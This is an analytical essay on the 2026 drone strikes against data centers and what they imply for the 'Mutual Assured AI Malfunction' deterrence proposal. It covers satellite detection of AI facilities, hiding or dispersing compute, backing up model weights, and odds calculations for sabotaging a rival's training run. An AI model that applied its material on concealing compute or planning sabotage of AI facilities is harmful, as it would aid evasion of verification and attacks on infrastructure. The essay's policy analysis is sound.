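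Russia's defence ministry claimed that Parkovy and a center belonging to the mobile operator Kyivstar provided communications and computing power to Ukraine's armed forces. On 26 September it said the data centers it had struck were relaying intelligence data. Some military use is plausible, since Ukraine's forces rely on software to plan operations and aim drones. But that reasoning would apply to almost any data center in the country, and the ministry's claim does not identify the servers or military units involved.

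The effects of the strikes confirm that civilians used these buildings. About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems, and the strikes disrupted television channels, a large bank and the state purchasing system. The disruption of one channel, Army TV, shows that a broadcaster with a military name depended on the damaged network, but it does not show that the network carried targeting data.

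Ukraine also had backups abroad. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv data center used by the hosting company MiroHost, but only about one in 20 of the company's customers suffered, because it had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Scientific American. The Ukrainian state also keeps critical data on servers in allied countries. Ukraine's forces are therefore less likely to have depended on any one of these buildings, although they may have used some of them.

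### Yandex's supercomputers

Ukraine's first targets were data centers belonging to Yandex, often described as Russia's Google. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that Ukraine attacked the sites in Sasovo on the night of 7–8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir that weekend. The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts.

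President Volodymyr Zelensky said the strikes were retaliation: "they have attacked and continue to attack our data centers. We responded." A senior official familiar with the operation said Ukraine wanted to show that it could attack data centers too, according to an article in the Armenian outlet MITK. The article also reports that the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. Nobody has published evidence that Russia's armed forces relied on Yandex's cloud. To retaliate, or to punish the Emirates, an attacker needs to know only who owns a building and how much the public depends on it.

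The evidence that the sites did AI work is much better. Sasovo reportedly housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI models, and Vladimir housed the third, called Galushkin. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* states that all three machines run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips from 2020. It cites Yandex's own web pages for both the locations and the chips. A Ukrainian planner could therefore have learned from those pages what the buildings contained.

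Company publicity can go out of date, since an operator can move computers or replace their chips without announcing it. It is also weak evidence of what the strikes destroyed. Yandex has not disclosed whether the strikes damaged any supercomputer, and the Council's prediction that Russia will struggle to replace the A100s matters only to the extent that it has lost them.

A total shutdown doesn't show whether a supercomputer was destroyed either. In a hypothetical example, a data center has ten equal halls, one of which holds the supercomputer, and drones wreck two halls at random. The chance that they wreck the supercomputer's hall is 20 percent, and the total risk to it is higher because smoke or water could ruin chips in the other halls. If the drones also destroy the building's power supply, everything stops, including machines that would work again once electricity returned. Users would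 see the same outage whether or not the supercomputer survived.

### Sberbank and VKontakte

On 14 October Ukraine struck a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express, calls it the bank's data center and AI hub. But the New York Times reported that Sberbank was still building it, according to UA.NEWS's *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war*, and the Council on Foreign Relations also describes it as under construction.

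The site was unfinished, which helps explain a Sberbank executive's statement that the strike had not affected operations. The statement could have been true even if the damage was severe, because a center that isn't yet running has few operations to lose. The strike is also poor evidence about current AI work. Ukraine may have known exactly what Sberbank intended to do there, but knowing about plans to train models is different from knowing about a training run in progress. Four days later, Ukraine hit a data center in St. Petersburg that served VKontakte, a social network comparable to Facebook.

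### Did the Yandex strikes silence Russian bots?

Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced the activity of bots (automated programs) on social media. Many people suspected that Yandex's servers were running Russian propaganda accounts. Two days after the Vladimir strike, Collins (2026), in *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes*, stated as fact that this traffic had collapsed.

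Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches* cites data from Cloudflare, an internet company that monitors traffic to many websites. Traffic from Yandex's search and cloud networks had fallen to between 10 and 15 percent of normal. But the search traffic came mostly from legitimate crawlers, the programs that read websites so that a search engine can list them. Malicious bots on the cloud network appeared to have moved to other hosts, including Radist and Selectel.

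Total bot traffic can therefore fall sharply while malicious traffic stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russian bots send 100 million requests a day, 80 million from search crawlers and 20 million from malicious programs. If the strikes cut crawler traffic to 15 percent of normal and the malicious programs all find new hosts, total traffic falls 68 percent, to 32 million requests a day, with the entire drop coming from the crawlers.

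Selectel was also one of the companies that Yandex had asked to help its cloud customers move after the strikes. The simplest explanation is that some people running malicious bots had rented computers from Yandex like any other customers, then moved elsewhere. That would mean Yandex had hosted the bots, but not that it had run them or that the buildings existed to host them.

Cloudflare's data doesn't fully test Zelensky's suggestion either, because he was talking about social media. The malicious activity that Cloudflare saw decline on Yandex's cloud was scanning and probing websites for weaknesses. Some X users reported seeing fewer bots, but they could have been influenced by what they had just read. A proper test would compare the posting rates of known propaganda accounts before and after the strikes.

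### What the strikes destroyed

Amazon announced in September that it had been "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of its damaged Gulf facilities, so customers with no other copy lost their data permanently. It said most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or from copies that were still accessible. These statements do not show whether any military data was lost.

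Estimates of the damage to Russian AI differ more sharply. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, an activist group, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations expected a further setback for Russia but a minimal effect on the global race. It noted that a Kremlin-aligned university had already estimated that the country was as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported in November that the industry had been short of chips and electricity before the attacks. The Council's account is more convincing, because the gap Klimarev attributes to the strikes largely existed before them.

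Nobody outside Yandex can say how far the strikes set back Russian AI. Most experts who spoke to the Associated Press expected repairs to take months, if not years. But the MITK article quotes Oleg Shakirov, a researcher on cyber policy, as saying that "no one really knows" the extent of the damage. He inferred that it was considerable because two of the centers were still offline. The outages are sound evidence that the strikes damaged the buildings' ability to operate, but estimating the setback to Russian AI would also require a count of the surviving chips.

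### No known frontier training run

No report of the 2026 strikes describes a frontier training run in any of these buildings. Such a run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Yandex's supercomputers trained AI models, but on old chips in a country well behind the leaders in AI. Sberbank's center was unfinished, and the accounts of Amazon's Gulf sites describe ordinary cloud services. A customer could have been training a large model on rented machines without the public knowing, but nothing published suggests that an attacker had found such a run.

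Iran has explicitly threatened a more relevant target, Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus whose partners include OpenAI and Nvidia. The original plan covered ten square miles, though the Emirates were reportedly reviewing it by September. The partners have announced the project and its purpose, so Iran would need little secret intelligence to choose it as a target. Finding an unannounced training run in a rented hall would be much harder, and none of the 2026 attacks tested whether an attacker could do it.

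## Applying the lessons to AI facilities

One prominent proposal for preventing a war over AI depends on rival governments being able to find and understand such training runs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If every government expected this, none would gain by bidding for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secret interference to open cyberattacks, with bombing as a last resort.

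Under MAIM, a government attacks because of what it thinks a rival is about to do, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened and so doesn't require guessing a rival's plans. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program, and MAIM needs the same kind of intelligence. The proposal assumes that spying on a rival's project is relatively easy and that governments can distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones in time. It acknowledges that the distinction could be difficult, since it opposes attacks on data centers that merely serve consumers.

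### The dispute over what rivals could see

Governments might watch the wrong things, Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). They can track chips, computing power and data centers, but progress may come from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data, which satellites can't photograph. He cites R1, a model that surprised senior US officials in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed it with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed. This example is good evidence that computing power alone is a poor measure of a rival's progress, but weaker evidence that rivals can't follow each other's research, because Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly, as Arnold also notes.

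Analysts could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. Iraq's aluminum tubes posed the same problem. Analysts could also miss an important new model design. Arnold thinks a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and that governments aware of this danger might attack early, on thin evidence.

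David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, found a circular argument in the proposal. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a government needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could instead threaten, for example, AI projects that aren't dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

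Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would cause trouble in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, since a frightened government might attack on bad intelligence even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But their reply doesn't solve the problem of bad intelligence, and someone who expects frequent mistakes could accept it and still prefer a policy that makes attacks less likely.

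They also argue that a deterrent threat doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them. Vagueness can help the government making a threat, but it doesn't help officials decide whether a rival has crossed the line. A cyberattack that blacks out a country is obvious, but the start of a dangerous project inside an AI company might look like ordinary work.

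Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to the circularity is that pressure could build gradually. Small acts of sabotage would signal alarm, talks would clarify the limits, and rivals would come to prefer inspections to an unrestrained race. This is possible, but Iran is a discouraging precedent because it shut inspectors out of the bombed sites after the June 2025 attacks.

### Whether a dangerous project exists

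According to Arnold, the major American AI companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence or AI that matches humans, while China's leading companies speak of achieving global leadership in AI by 2030. So the programs plainly exist in a loose sense, but it is hard to decide which activities count as part of them, as it was with the footnote in the 2007 estimate on Iran.

Hendrycks has proposed watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Today, people use AI to help with research. But AI systems may take over the work gradually, and MIRI expects no obvious moment at which a rival could say that someone had crossed the line. A government that waits until no humans are involved will act very late, but if it acts earlier, it will be treating ordinary research as a threat.

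In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. This disagreement matters for intelligence because it determines what analysts must look for. A rival might be able to tolerate missing one project for a few months if progress stays gradual, but otherwise it could get only a few months' warning.

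### Finding the buildings

Large AI data centers are much easier to find than the reactor at al-Kibar was. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists them in a public database that at launch covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the database covered 86 sites by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the coverage at 45 percent on 6 November, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. A small group compiled the database mostly from public sources, so a government with spies and better satellites can presumably find more.

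Epoch's analysts look for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts had compared al-Kibar with Yongbyon in much the same way, although Syria had disguised its reactor, while Amazon had no reason to disguise its data centers.

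The cooling equipment also helps Epoch AI estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of AI chips.

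These methods work much less well for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how detection changes with the number of chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The table combines their figures with an estimate from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

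| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How distinctive it looks from above | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very distinctive | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually distinctive | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles many commercial buildings | No estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing to distinguish it | 10,000–30,000 |

The main evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts comes from a computer program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study based on public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

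More efficient chips will make a given amount of computing harder to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that takes 130 megawatts with H100s would take 10 megawatts with chips about five and a half years newer. But the largest sites are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

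### What the computers are doing

Unlike a reactor, which can't quickly be turned into another kind of plant, a data center can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without any change to the building. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same site to experiment on, train and run models. Even when Epoch AI has analysed a site well, it often doesn't know who is using it, because AI companies rent computers from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under secret arrangements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also acknowledges that images don't directly show the chips inside.

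Analysts could look for indirect signs, such as unusual security or steady power use, but a sign that is fairly reliable at one site can mislead when they search hundreds. Suppose dangerous work is under way at 5 of the world's roughly 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, and an indicator appears at 90 percent of those sites and 5 percent of the others. Analysts would find it at 4.5 dangerous sites on average and at about 25 harmless ones, so a site with the indicator would have only a 15 percent chance of being dangerous. The calculation resembles the one for the Al-Shifa soil sample, but here an attacker would have a list of about 30 sites and could not tell from the indicator which were dangerous.

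People inside the companies could tell a rival much more. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax", which would make a facility's purpose easier to establish than it was in Iraq. Arnold agrees about Western companies but thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. So China might understand American projects better than the United States understands Chinese ones. Companies would have a strong reason to improve their security once they learned that leaks could lead to an attack.

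Even a well-placed spy might not be able to say what a training run is for, because general abilities improve together. As MIRI points out, a company that trains a model to be the best programmer on the market will probably also improve the model's ability to do AI research. Even if the spy truthfully reported that the company wants to sell programming help, the model could still alarm a rival government.

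### How much time is left

Nuclear analysts can start with a quantity of material. Experts disagree about how many kilograms a bomb needs, but they are all measuring the same substance. AI has no accepted equivalent. The nearest candidate is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Four proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each with a top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second by Epoch AI's figures. At 40 percent of that speed, the site would perform about 8 × 10^18 operations a second. It would reach the lowest limit in a day and a half and the highest in about four years, so two analysts with the same knowledge of the building could give very different warnings if they applied different limits.

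The limits are also proposed rules rather than measurements of where danger begins. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so any limit would need to fall over time. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it, and they have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities, according to MIRI. A foreign agency that copied a company's internal forecasts would face the same uncertainty.

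Estimates of the final stage differ just as much. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to respond. MIRI finds it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for anyone to identify it and react. Israel took about five months to strike al-Kibar after it obtained the photographs, even though the target was a fixed building and the photographs were unusually good. If a recursion took several months, a government would have to do most of its spying before the recursion began.

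Satellite images can help predict when a data center will switch on, but that date doesn't show when the computers inside will produce a dangerous model, or whether they ever will. Decision-makers may still be tempted to use it as a deadline because they can see it coming, as Begin used the start-up of Osirak.

### Hidden and substitute sites

Today's data centers are visible partly because their owners have little reason to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect power lines to reveal the largest sites and consider it unlikely that any large data center now relies on buried lines. But Iraq's enrichment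 plant at Tarmiya drew power through a buried line from a distant 150-megawatt substation, which could have supplied about 100,000 H100s.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that hardening them would take time a company needs for competing. Hardening would be a real burden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could technically support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that it would be extremely hard to maintain and would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost. Underground sites would be easier to maintain. A government that expected an attack might accept the expense and difficulty of a hidden site, as Iran did when it built Fordow inside a mountain. A threat of sabotage could therefore make the targets harder to find.

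Counting chips gives a rough limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think analysts could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but chips that are unaccounted for aren't necessarily hidden. In 2002, American analysts made the mistake of assuming that Iraq's missing chemicals were hidden.

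An owner may not need a secret site if it can use several known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten mention training methods that need little communication between sites, so smaller and more scattered facilities can do the work. If an owner split 100,000 chips evenly among ten sites, exchanging data over long distances may slow the work, but an attacker who destroyed one site would remove only a tenth of the chips, and the owner could continue. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. A project that needed as much capacity as Colossus 2 would need about 14 sites like Horinger, and an attacker would have to find most of them.

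A company that loses its own building could also rent another, as some customers of the Russian and Ukrainian data centers bombed in 2026 did. Ordinary customers would have to give up capacity, but a government that considered the project vital could force them to. The possible substitute sites therefore include much of a country's commercial computing, most of which has no connection to the project before an attack.

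### What would survive

Iran may have needed a flatbed truck to move uranium into the Isfahan tunnels. A trained AI model is much easier to move because it consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in about 13 minutes.

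The owner of an AI model can also copy it and keep the original. If inspectors knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium and found all of it, they could be confident that none of that stock was hidden elsewhere. Inspectors who found a copy of an AI model wouldn't know how many others existed. They could keep a record of the copies at one site, but they couldn't establish continuity of knowledge for the model itself.

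| Item | Can the owner copy it? | Can inspectors count all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | No; the owner must produce more | Yes, if they know the original amount |
| Model weights | Yes, in minutes | No |
| AI chips | No; the owner must buy or make more | Largely, if they have sales records and access |
| Research methods | Yes, in documents or by teaching | No |

An unfinished training run can also survive, because developers save their progress as they go. MIRI notes that after sabotage they could restart from the last good version. If a company saved a copy elsewhere every day and its building was destroyed, it would lose at most a day of computation, plus the time needed to find other computers. The staff would probably survive too, since many could work elsewhere, and they would remember which methods had worked. Iraq's nuclear scientists also survived the 1991 bombing.

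But weights are useless without chips to run them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the trillion-weight model would take 13 of them. A small company could afford that, and could use the model for a modest number of tasks. Running thousands of AI researchers at once, or training a better model, would take far more chips. A government that destroyed enough of its rival's chips could leave the rival with a copy it couldn't fully use. Syria was in a similar position when it had reactor fuel but no reactor.

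Chips are also hard to replace. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block this supply for months or years. The difficulty of replacing chips is the strongest reason to think that destroying a data center could matter even if every file survives. The loss would matter less if the owner had many chips left, because a country can often take over another data center, while it has no such substitute for a plutonium reactor.

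### Putting the probabilities together

Suppose an attacker wants to end an AI project permanently and believes the following:

- There is a 95 percent chance that it has located the right site.
- If so, there is an 80 percent chance that the site serves the suspected purpose.
- If both are true, there is a 60 percent chance that the owner has no substitute site.
- If all of that is true, there is a 30 percent chance that no copy of the model survives.

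These numbers are invented, but each judgment sounds respectable on its own except perhaps the last. The chance that all four are true is:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 0.14

The attack would therefore have about a 14 percent chance of ending the project, even though the attacker is 95 percent sure of the address. Satellite images that made the location certain would raise the chance of success only to 14.4 percent. Doubling the chance that no copy survives, from 30 to 60 percent, would double the chance of success to 27 percent, but it is hard to see how an attacker could justify assuming 60 percent. Even 30 percent looks high for a company that backs up its work. At 5 percent, the chance of success would be about 2 percent.

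An analyst has to estimate each of the four probabilities assuming that the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions are related. For example, an owner careful enough to disguise a site's purpose is probably careful enough to keep copies elsewhere. Estimating the probabilities separately and then multiplying them could easily give the wrong answer.

### If the aim is only delay

An attacker who only wants to slow the project doesn't need to destroy every copy and might gain something even if the owner has another site.

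| Aim | What must be true | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| End the project | Right site, right purpose, no substitute, no copy | 14% |
| Leave it without enough computers for a time | Right site, right purpose, no substitute | 46% |
| Interrupt it at least briefly | Right site, right purpose | 76% |

The 76 percent figure may look attractive, but it leaves a 24 percent chance that the attacker hits the wrong site or misunderstands what the right one is doing. It also says nothing about the length of the interruption. Suppose that the attack delays the project by 12 months if the owner has no substitute site and by 2 months if it does. The average delay is then about 6 months:

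0.76 × (0.60 × 12 + 0.40 × 2) ≈ 6.1

Twelve months is a plausible figure for an owner who must rebuild, since Epoch AI finds that companies can turn empty land into one of the largest AI data centers in under two years. The average also assumes that the owner doesn't work harder after the attack. If the government responded by giving the project more money, chips and protection, and this brought completion six months closer, the attack would have gained nothing. Iraq responded in this way after the Osirak raid, when it expanded its nuclear program.

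Hendrycks and Khoja consider delay useful because they expect it to slow a bid for dominance, force the rival to spend money on protection and leave time for talks. MIRI doubts that the prospect of delay would deter a state that sees superintelligence as a matter of survival. Abecassis reports that in war games he has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. A few games are weak evidence of how real governments would act, but the result is unsurprising, since developers can restore saved versions of their models and replace some of the damaged equipment.

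In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make a related objection. A government that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that continues and is attacked, so it might prefer to continue and hope to avoid the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can escalate and that continuing would have other harmful consequences. If those include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, though, the threat comes much closer to ordinary war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns of a similar outcome if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because the arrangement would then depend on threats to use missiles.

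Other proposals depend less on intelligence agencies. Abecassis suggests setting limits earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily than a model's abilities. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr favours mutual restraint and greater resilience over threats of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. They would have the United States prepare to withstand an adversary's advanced AI without trying to restrict the pace of progress.

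A country can prepare its own defenses without identifying a secret project abroad, but those defenses won't help much if superintelligence is as decisive as Hendrycks and his colleagues fear. Limits on chips would address that danger more directly. Chips are the part of an AI project that most resembles enriched uranium, since an owner can't copy them and inspectors can count them. Inspectors would need regular access to factories and data centers to keep the count accurate. Bombing a data center would probably end that access, and the attacker's analysts would then have to estimate how many chips had survived and how many the owner had moved before the attack.
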